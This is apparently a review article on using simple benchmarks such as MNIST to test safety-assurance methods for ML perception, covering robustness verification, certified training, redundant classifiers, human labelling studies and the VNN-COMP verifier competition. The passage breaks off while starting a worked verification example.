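# Simple benchmarks as steps toward safety assurance of machine learning perception

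## Why perception systems are first tested on simple data

Safety assurance of machine learning perception means showing, with evidence, that a system that interprets camera images or other sensor data is acceptably safe for its use. Researchers usually first test methods for doing this on data far smaller than any product will handle. A grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, gives a neural network 784 input values, while a frame from a vehicle's camera gives it a million or more. Researchers call simple datasets or problems toy benchmarks when they use them to test a method without claiming that the data represent the task a product will face. The best known is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Others consist of cropped photographs of traffic signs or computer-generated points in a plane.

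### What counts as a correct output

Perception means turning sensor data into statements about what is present and where. Its simplest form is classification, which means identifying the object in an image. A digit classifier produces ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. That answer is correct if it matches the label, and people rarely disagree about the label.

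Detection puts a box around each object and names it. The correct output is a list of unknown length, and a box can be slightly off without being wrong, so testers have to decide how much error to accept. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A detector can also miss an object, report it twice or report one that is not there. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a reduced YOLO-family detector that takes a colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels but outputs 21,125 numbers, covering five candidate boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property to prove is that at least one box still has the same object label, with enough confidence, when the image changes slightly. This property can hold no matter how many false boxes the detector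 reports elsewhere in the image.

Segmentation labels every pixel, and a camera frame has a million or more. Annotators disagree about where a kerb ends. A few hundred mislabelled pixels along that kerb may not matter, but the same number could cover all of a distant child.

These difficulties stem from what safety engineers call the semantic gap, the distance between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon at the level of pixel values, meaning that no individual value defines one. A requirement to detect pedestrians doesn't specify from what distance, how much of a person a parked car may hide, or whether a cyclist counts. The gap almost disappears for images of digits, which is a large part of their appeal as test data.

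### What a safety case asks for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational domain, which is the conditions the system is supposed to work in, such as types of road, weather and light. A system can be acceptably safe even if its detector sometimes fails. For a perception component, the safety case must state what the component has to get right within that domain, give evidence of how often and how badly it falls short, and explain what the rest of the system does when that happens.

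Developers of ordinary software have long supplied such evidence by reviewing the source code and running tests that exercise every part of it. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a 2019 review for the car industry, Borg, Englund and colleagues point out that neither technique suits a network whose behaviour depends on perhaps hundreds of millions of trained weights. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, the industry still had no consensus in 2023 on which methods would suffice instead.

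The candidate methods produce three different kinds of evidence. One is a proof that covers every input in a region, whereas an ordinary test checks a single input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this difference as the reason for formal verification in cars, aircraft and medicine. However, someone must first describe the region mathematically, and there is no agreed formula for conditions such as "a wet road at dusk".

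Testers can estimate a failure rate without such a formula by running the system on many inputs and counting the errors. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those inputs match the operational profile, the probability distribution of what the system will meet in use. The rate is also an average, so a system with a low rate can still fail on every image of some rare and dangerous type.

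A safety argument about a whole system connects perception errors to harm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that networks such as YOLO and the lane finder LaneNet come without any specification of how wrong they can be. The paper proposes starting with a controller that would keep the vehicle safe if perception were perfect, then adding a "perception contract", a bound on the error of the real perception module. If some state consistent with the module's output could endanger safety, the system may need to correct that output before acting on it. Researchers have used such contracts to verify vision-based lane keeping and automated drone landing. For lane keeping, the argument concerns whether the vehicle stays in its lane, so a perception error that the controller can tolerate does not undermine it.

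### Proving that small changes do not matter

Most of the proofs concern one property, local robustness. Take an image x as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and write class(x) for the class to which the network gives its highest score. The network is locally robust at x if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the max-norm distance, the largest difference at any one pixel, and ε is the perturbation radius. With ε = 0.1, all 784 pixels of a digit can change at once, each by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. If the formula holds and the network classifies x correctly, it also classifies every other image in the region correctly. Testing could never establish this, because with 256 grey levels per pixel, the region around one digit contains more than 10^1100 different images.

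A verifier is a program that tries to determine by calculation whether a property holds for every allowed input. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an allowed input for which the property fails) or no verdict. A sound verifier never proves a false property. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a complete verifier as one that, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful, since its incompleteness only means that it sometimes returns no verdict.

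The verifier usually computes a lower bound, valid over the whole region, on the margin by which the correct class outscores each of the others. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Quick methods, such as carrying an interval of possible values for each pixel through the layers, often give a bound too loose to be conclusive. A complete verifier then uses a method called branch and bound. It splits the problem into parts, bounds each part separately, and keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

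Exact verification can take a lot of computation because a network's input space may divide into a huge number of pieces. Most of the networks in question use ReLU neurons, which pass a value on if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Within each piece, the same neurons stay on, so the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but the formula changes from one piece to the next. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of pieces, which is on the order of n to the power (ℓ − 1)d for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. With 100 neurons in a single hidden layer, that expression equals 10,000 for two inputs and 10^20 for ten. A second hidden layer of the same width squares both figures. The paper also proves that going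 through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

These results concern the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under another standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even after small random changes to all of its weights. The difficulty therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not cover typical trained networks, which may well be easier to verify.

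Measurements on trained networks give mixed evidence on whether larger networks are harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report on six classifiers of small colour photographs, all trained specifically to be provable. The winning program of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions and ran out of time on 2,994. For one pair of networks, widening the layers raised the share of timeouts from 6.58% to 14.33%, but for another pair, tested at a larger radius, it made no difference. Size alone also does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The same program proved all 18 properties set for VGGNet16, a network with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. On the Collins Aerospace entry, with 1.2 million inputs, the best verifiers settled all six questions by finding counterexamples,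 so the entry did not test their ability to prove properties.

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers usually want to know whether a network is robust for all relevant images, not just one. Most verifiers check the region around each image separately, so computation that is manageable for one digit quickly adds up over many images.

### Reasons for starting small

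One reason to start with simple data is that experiments run quickly. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) compares MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the fruit fly, on which geneticists worked out much of their science before anyone sequenced a human genome. A strong digit classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute to train, so a researcher whose idea fails can try again the same afternoon. Several techniques that are now standard, including convolutional networks, began as MNIST experiments. Fast training also helps safety researchers, who can test a method for estimating failure rates by training many networks and checking how often the estimate is right.

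Small problems also have known answers. When verifiers disagree about a large network, often no one can say which is right. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns 100 random logic formulas with known answers into small networks, so a wrong verdict reveals a bug in the verifier. For very small trained networks, a complete verifier can compute the correct answers. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes networks with one layer of ten neurons, on which the verifier Marabou always reaches a conclusion. Researchers can then run a faster, approximate method on the same networks and measure its error against Marabou's results. Similarly, if almost everyone agrees that an image shows a 7, a different output is probably the network's mistake and not the annotator's.

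Simple data is also easier to share. Anyone can download the digits, and thirteen verifiers could compete in 2026 because they all used the same networks and properties in a common format. When a result depends on a manufacturer's private road recordings, outsiders cannot repeat it or check it for flaws.

Simple data can also help researchers find out why a network behaves as it does. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained digit networks on deliberately altered images to make them robust, then inspected the weights by eye. The robust networks used only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it acted as a threshold, ignoring a pixel until its value passed a certain level. Nobody could understand a full-size road detector by looking at its weights this way. Simplicity also helps when building safety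 cases. In 2021, Burton and colleagues built one for a deliberately simple machine learning function, which let them rely on properties of the model and its surroundings that they could establish with high certainty.

### When the data do the work

Those threshold filters also illustrate the usual objection to toy benchmarks, that a method may succeed because the data are simple. Nearly all pixels in MNIST are black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer of the two removes any small change and loses almost nothing of the digit.

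In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how much data a robust classifier needs, first in theory and then in experiments. They compared two artificial kinds of data with d input values. In the first, each class is a Gaussian cloud of points around a centre. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d, whatever the learning algorithm. In the second, every input value is either +1 or −1. One example is again enough for an accurate classifier, and thresholding the inputs first makes it robust to any change smaller than 1 without more data.

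Results on real images largely matched the theory. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to an ordinary digit network gave robustness close to the best then known at ε = 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Robust training gave about 90% accuracy under attack on the digits and 47% on the photographs, where accuracy without an attack was about 87%. Those figures are from 2018, but photographs are still difficult. The CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues present as state of the art have a certified accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly and proved robust) of at most 66.04% at ε = 2/255 and 35.49% at ε = 8/255. Both radii are much smaller than the 0.1 used in the digit experiment.

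*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares models trained on MNIST digits with models trained on CIFAR-10 across three network designs, from a plain fully connected network to the much deeper ResNet50. The digit models were more robust in every comparison except the first round of training for ResNet50. A researcher who had tested a defence only on MNIST could easily have credited the defence with robustness that came from the digits.

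A model that thresholds its input by rounding each pixel is robust to changes of up to about 0.5, which is enough to alter what a person sees. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contains pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical after rounding, so the model confidently puts both in the same class. The model satisfies the formula for local robustness and still gives a wrong answer. A proof of robustness is therefore useful only at a radius within which the true label stays the same, and choosing that radius requires human judgement.

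MNIST can also be so easy that mediocre methods score nearly as well as good ones. Greydanus reports 94% accuracy for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and over 99% for both fully connected and convolutional networks. On MNIST-1D, a replacement Greydanus designed with only 40 input values, the same three models score 32%, 68% and 94%. MNIST's weakness therefore comes more from the particular dataset than from its small size, and a well-chosen toy benchmark can be more demanding than a larger one.

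### Testing a method and judging a product

Tests on digits can show that a method works, for example that a verifier's proofs are correct or that an estimate of the failure rate is close to the true rate. Such results can help an engineer choose a tool, but they cannot serve in the safety case as evidence that the vehicle's own network will recognise a stop sign. That evidence has to concern the trained network that goes into the vehicle and account for the vehicle's camera, its operational domain, and the errors its brakes and steering can tolerate.

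How well a result on simple data carries over to harder problems depends on the kind of result. A sound verification algorithm is sound for networks of every size it supports, as long as the program implements it faithfully, but its speed on small networks may not carry over to large ones. Negative results tend to carry over better than positive ones. Schmidt and colleagues point out that any richer kind of data able to imitate their Gaussian clouds has the same need for more examples. Positive results have no comparable guarantee. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, the rule by which a neuron turns its input into an output. It clearly beat the standard choices on MNIST-1D but ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

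## Handwritten digits: robustness proofs and their limits

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of single handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled it in the 1990s from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had collected from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. They scaled every digit to a similar size and centred it in its frame.

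MNIST was already familiar and easy to use when researchers began to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a network fail. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* notes that defending against small pixel changes on MNIST began as a toy task and proved much harder than expected. The paper also argues for continuing to use MNIST despite its peculiarities, because its nearly binary pixels and well-separated classes make it the dataset on which such a defence is most likely to work. A failure on MNIST is therefore more informative than a success. Researchers have since used the digits for many other purposes, including estimating failure rates and, on larger canvases, locating objects.

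### Two networks that check each other

Engineers often install two sensors and compare their readings to make a measurement more dependable. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tried the same idea on digit classifiers as a first step toward dependable machine learning. They were concerned that most classifiers cannot output "don't know". Such a classifier names a digit whatever the image shows, and in a safety function, a wrong answer that looks like a right one is dangerous. Using two networks and a voter adds a third possible outcome besides right and wrong, "undecided", for images on which the networks disagree.

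The experiment used five small networks designed for a programmable chip, with weights of only one or two bits each. The two fully connected networks classified 98.40% and 98.49% of the test digits correctly, and the three convolutional ones between 99.51% and 99.61%.

Doran and Reif saw no point in running two identical networks, because one network given the same image 10,000 times had produced the same output every time. A copy with the same weights will misread every digit that the original misreads, so comparing their outputs can expose only random hardware faults, such as a flipped memory bit. Detecting those faults is still worthwhile, and *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) later examined lockstep designs, in which two processors run the same computation side by side.

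Pairs of different networks did better. In the pair with the fewest undetected errors, the fully connected network made 151 errors on the 10,000 test images and the convolutional one made 42. They agreed on the same wrong digit 17 times. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong together on fewer than one image (0.0151 × 0.0042 × 10,000 ≈ 0.6). Voting caught 25 of the convolutional network's 42 errors, but it also turned 127 of that network's correct answers into "undecided". Pairing the two fully connected networks helped even less, since they gave the same wrong digit on 112 images, at least 70% of each network's errors. The errors probably overlap because all the networks learned from the same images and some test digits are badly written.

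Doran and Reif tried other ways to make the networks differ. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training set and added their scores. They found it encouraging that the combined accuracy, 99.50% to 99.57%, was close to that of one network trained on all the images, but it was never higher. Adding scores also always produces a digit, so the "undecided" outcome disappears. They then took the eleven 8s that one network had misread and rotated each through a full circle. The network recognised every one at some angle, but in use nobody would know which angle to trust.

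Research on automated driving supports the same conclusion. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports a correlation close to 0.60 for even the most diverse networks, whereas independent networks would have a correlation of zero. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but in preliminary experiments it also made the individual networks worse. This matters for a safety case because the usual calculation for redundant parts multiplies their failure rates, which is valid only if the parts fail independently.

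### How certified accuracy rose

Unlike voting, a proof of local robustness offers a guarantee about digits outside the test set, though only for images close to a tested one. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with one hidden layer and proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could not raise its test error above 35%, which means its certified accuracy at radius 0.1 was at least 65%.

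At about the same time, Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017) proved an error below 5.8% at the same radius for a deeper, convolutional network. Such proofs are difficult because each ReLU neuron whose input could be either positive or negative bends the set of possible outputs. Wong and Kolter replaced the bent line in each such neuron's graph with a triangle that contains it, which makes the set of possible outputs larger but simpler in shape. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in this larger set, it scores highest for every allowed image. They bounded the worst case using extra passes through a modified version of the network instead of a general-purpose solver. This was much slower than ordinary training, but fast enough to train the network to make the bound small.

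The same calculation can help detect altered digits while the network is in use. Suppose someone changes a digit by at most 0.1 per pixel, and this changes the network's output. The original digit is then within 0.1 of the altered one but has a different output, so a proof of robustness around the altered digit must fail. A system that flags every input without a proof will catch all such alterations, but it will also flag some harmless digits.

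A cruder method soon did better. Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, simply tracked an interval of possible values for each neuron. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and biases b, then its outputs before the ReLU step have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

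where |W| means W with every minus sign removed. The intervals are too wide because they ignore connections between neurons. If a neuron subtracts one value from another and both depend on the same pixel, the method lets the first be at its highest while the second is at its lowest, even if no image could produce that combination. On an ordinary network the errors pile up from layer to layer until the result is useless.

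Gowal and colleagues got around this by training the network so that the intervals became tight. They started with ordinary training at radius zero, then slowly raised the radius and gave more weight to the worst case that the intervals allow. At radius 0.3, intervals alone gave an error bound of 8.21%, and an exact solver that needs far more computation only lowered it to 8.05%. With the smallest network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with two minutes for Wong and Kolter's method. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) then combined intervals with tighter linear bounds to make the training more stable.

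| Result on MNIST | Certified accuracy, radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 65% | – | – |
| Wong and Kolter | 94.2% | – | – |
| Best earlier result cited by Gowal and colleagues | 96.33% | 80.68% | – |
| Interval training in 2018, Gowal and colleagues | 97.77% | 91.95% | 85.12% |

Progress since then has been slow, mainly because there is little left to gain. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report 98.53% at radius 0.1 and 93.98% at radius 0.3, the highest figures in their comparison. They first train a teacher network on altered images. A second network is then trained on altered images to match the teacher's outputs for the unaltered originals, while also keeping its intervals narrow. The teacher shows that a network can resist attacks and still be very hard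 to verify. It withstood a strong set of attacks on 98.97% of the test digits at radius 0.1, yet a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per digit, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

Part of the apparent progress comes from better tuning. In the same comparison, plain interval training with well-chosen settings reaches 98.26% at radius 0.1 and 93.80% at radius 0.3, so the newest method leads by 27 and 18 digits in 10,000. *CTBENCH* (Mao et al., 2024), the source of those retuned figures, found that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably once older ones are tuned as carefully. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that researchers in this field commonly choose settings using the same images on which they report results. Choosing settings on separate images instead gave worse results on CIFAR-10,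 a set of small colour photographs, for every method the paper compared. If the same is true for digits, a lead of 18 images is very weak evidence that the newest method is better.

Mao and colleagues also observe that certified networks make many of the same mistakes, so having two of them vote would probably lead to the same problem Doran and Reif had.

Researchers still test new verification methods on handwritten digits early on. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses an MNIST network with 166,406 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and a somewhat larger network for CIFAR-10. *BernBRS* (2026) studies networks built from a different kind of neuron, using digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

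### When the true label changes

These percentages are meaningful only if the true label stays the same throughout the region. At radius 0.5 it does not, because a uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, lies within 0.5 of every possible image. A network therefore cannot be robust at that radius around both a 3 and a 7. At radius 0.4 the regions need not overlap, but a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and black background can brighten to 0.4, so a new stroke can look almost as bright as an old one.

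*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* illustrates the danger with an artificial problem. Each data point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. It uses only 490 of the coordinates to measure distance from the centre, but still classifies nearly all test points correctly. Changing only the ten ignored coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one. The classifier's output then stays the same even though the correct answer has changed, so a test that checks only for changes in the output will miss the error.

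The same five researchers continued that work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), asking whether the same thing happens with real digits. For each of 100 random test images, they searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved the test image toward that digit as far as the radius permitted. One of them also altered 50 images by hand in a simple image editor, under the same limits.

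Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The researchers counted an altered image's label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. At radius 0.3, this happened for 21% of the automatically altered images and 26% of those altered by hand. At radius 0.4, it happened for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand.

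The researchers then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a proof of 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its output matched the original label 96% of the time, as one would expect from a robust network, but matched the label that people now gave only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it shows that the output stays the same, and for most of these images the output should have changed.

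The human results also limit what any network could achieve. If a region contains an image that people read as a different digit, a network that gives the same output throughout the region must be wrong about that image. People changed their label for 88% of the hand-altered digits at radius 0.4, so a constant output could be correct throughout the region for at most about 12% of them. At radius 0.3 this maximum is around 75%, well below the 93.98% that Melis and colleagues certify. These are rough estimates from small samples, and the true limits could be lower, since a more skilful editor might lead people to change more labels.

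Some of the published counts are inconsistent. Both papers also tested a limit on how many pixels may change, rather than by how much. Under that limit, the text of the 2019 paper gives 48 changed labels out of 100, while its table gives 55. Only 48 adds up to 100 with the 34 images that kept their label and the 18 without agreement. For radius 0.3, the text gives 14 changed labels and the table 21. The lower number would put the ceiling for automatically altered images at 86%, still below the certified figure.

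Robust training seems to make this kind of error more common. Tramèr and colleagues looked at images altered by up to 0.3 for which people had changed their label. An ordinary network's output matched the new label 33% of the time, while the output of a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. Across a series of networks, training against larger changes made matches with people's labels less frequent. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one on these heavily altered images. This does not contradict a proof at radius 0.1, which covers only much smaller changes. The human study did not include radius 0.1, but changing the label people give is much harder at that radius, so the 98.53% figure is more reliable than the results at larger radii.

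A network can ignore so much and still classify the test set almost perfectly, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how uniform MNIST is. The number of bright pixels should be a poor guide to whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. A network can rely on such features because the test set contains no faint or half-altered digits on which they would fail. When the researchers added small rotations and shifts to the training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

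A robustness proof is supposed to cover every image in its region, likely or not, so it is no defence that nobody will ever show a postal scanner a 3 that someone has carefully faded into a 5. Most of the alterations that these proofs guard against are just as unlikely. The obvious remedy is to shrink the radius so that the region excludes such images, but the 2019 paper notes that a single radius for all digits may not work well, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A better measure of distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification problem, since one could then classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

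### Learning which changes to allow

Another response is to give up on pixel-by-pixel limits and learn from data which changes occur in practice. Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, propose doing this with a generator, a second neural network that produces altered images. The generator takes an image x and a short list of numbers z that controls the alteration, and outputs a new image G(x, z). The property to prove is that

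class(G(x, z)) = the true label of x, for every z within a set distance of a typical value.

A verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one long network with z as its input. The proof then covers a region in the space of alterations. This space has far fewer dimensions than the 784 pixels, and the region can include images whose pixels differ greatly from those of x.

The developers of the verifier Marabou turned this idea into a small public benchmark. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes it as an MNIST classifier joined to a generator that has learned to shear digits, slanting them like italic type. The 2026 competition still used the benchmark.

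Slanting a digit hardly ever turns it into another digit, so a proof about shear is less likely to certify wrong labels than a proof at radius 0.4. The weak point is the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which a learned set of changes can stand in for the real ones. If training has gone well enough, for most real pairs of an original and a shifted image, some allowed z produces an image within a small distance β of the shifted one. The real shifted image may not be in the set, in which case the proof does not cover it. This closeness condition also does not prevent the generator from producing images that people would label differently.

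Researchers could check the generator's output for shear against a simple formula. A learned set would be most useful for changes that have no such formula, such as rain on a camera lens. For those changes, the evidence that the generator is accurate would have to come from testing, and a safety case that relied on the proof would depend on that testing too.

### Bird or bicycle

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, took the opposite approach and removed the limit on changes to an image. They proposed a contest in which a model must tell birds from bicycles. An attacker may submit any image, whether altered, drawn or photographed, as long as the human judges all agree on which of the two it shows and find the answer obvious. This avoids the problem with the digits, because people decide the correct answer for each submitted image instead of inferring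 it from a nearby one.

The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart in any image and standard networks can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test photographs, yet the task is too hard to solve without machine learning. Several people labelled each photograph, and the organisers dropped any that the labellers disagreed on.

A model could also abstain, the "don't know" answer that Doran and Reif found missing from ordinary classifiers. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of normal photographs. A model could abstain on every attacker's image, but a single confident mistake would count as a defeat. The first model to survive 90 days with its code and weights open to attackers would win half the prize money.

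Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with a few fixed attacks. It included a two-class version of MNIST. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the scores, which exclude the 20% of images on which each model was least confident. A digit network trained to resist small pixel changes scored 100% on normal digits and 0% on digits that an attacker had rotated and shifted. On birds and bicycles, an ordinary network scored 92.2% against rotations and shifts but only 1.6% against small pixel changes. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every warm-up test.

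That should have led to the main contest. According to the project's status note from April 2020, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's listing of the project, updated in December 2025, still shows that date. The main contest apparently never opened, so nobody knows how the perfect entry would have fared against attackers who could study it and submit whatever they liked. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to work only against the fixed attacks.

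### From digits to photographs

Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that defences that seemed to work on MNIST often failed on CIFAR-10. Certified training allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers apply the same method to both datasets and a verifier checks the result. The table shows figures from Melis and colleagues, who used the same seven-layer design throughout. The teacher is the attack-resistant network that the verifier could not certify.

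| Dataset and radius | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Provable network's ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (about 0.008) | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (about 0.031) | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

Making a network provably robust at radius 0.1 lowers its accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits by only 0.22 percentage points. On photographs, the drop is nearly 20 points at radius 8/255, which is less than a third as large, and the resulting network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images. This trade-off is probably the main obstacle to using such networks in a product, and an engineer who had seen only the MNIST results would have no reason to expect it.

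The ranking of methods also changes between MNIST and CIFAR-10. SortNet, a network with an unusual architecture, has the lowest certified accuracy of the six methods in the MNIST comparison at both radii, but the highest on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where its 40.39% is more than four points ahead of the next method. SortNet's figures come from its own developers, so differences in tuning may partly explain the change. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues similarly found that interval training did better than Wong and Kolter's approach on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Here the radius may matter more than the kind of image, since Wong and Kolter's approach was also competitive on digits when the radius was small.

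Results on CIFAR-10 have not risen as quickly as those on MNIST. In 2018, interval training certified 32.04% of the photographs at a radius of 8/255, and the best result for a standard ReLU network in the 2026 comparison is less than four percentage points higher. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled and that the oldest methods are still among the best when ordinary accuracy also matters.

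The problem of wrong labels seems to carry over to photographs, although it is not yet pressing. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Proofs for photographs are still well short of those radii. If certified training improves enough to reach them, the same problem will arise as with digits at 0.3 and 0.4.

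## Standard small problems for testing verification tools

A certified accuracy can be wrong if the verifier that computed it has a bug. Researchers test verifiers by running them on shared collections of small problems, mainly at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues published the results of the 2026 competition in November.

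### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For example, the task might be to determine within 100 seconds whether a digit classifier is locally robust around a particular image of a 7 at radius 0.03. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The regular track consists of the proposed benchmarks that at least half of the entrants vote for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Many of the benchmarks involve images, including ones for traffic signs and a small object detector, while others come from malware detection, power grids and aircraft collision avoidance. The organisers run every program themselves, on rented computers of equal cost.

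A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. Guessing therefore improves a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best entrant on each benchmark scores 100. Without this step, safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances, would count 90 times as much as the smallest benchmark, which has 12.

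The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the submitted input through the network, using a fixed version of the standard program ONNX Runtime, and seeing whether the output breaks the property. They have no such check for proofs. If one verifier returns a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers decide between them by testing the counterexample, but if nobody finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points.

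The check on counterexamples can be unreliable because different hardware can round numbers differently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to a millionth. With this tolerance, the number of wrong verdicts rose from 55 to 437 for the program SobolBox and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

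The strict scoring had also given credit for contradictory answers. On safeNLP, SobolBox got credit for 795 proofs and the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, for 647 counterexamples. There were only 1,080 instances, so at least 362 must have been credited as both proved and disproved. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, which doesn't prove the property.

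For 2026 the organisers changed the rule so that the submitted input must lie exactly inside the allowed region. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample overrules any proof. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against a verifier that returned a proof, so opposite answers can still both earn points.

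### A proof on a network with two neurons

The leading verifiers combine branch and bound with bound propagation, the calculation of limits on a network's output. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this works. Let the input x be any number from −2 to 2, and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x + 1), m = b − a + 0.25.

Here m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the property to prove is that m > 0 for every allowed x. The property is true because m is 0.25 up to x = −1, rises to 1.25 at x = 0 and stays there. Nobody could work this out by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, so a verifier calculates bounds.

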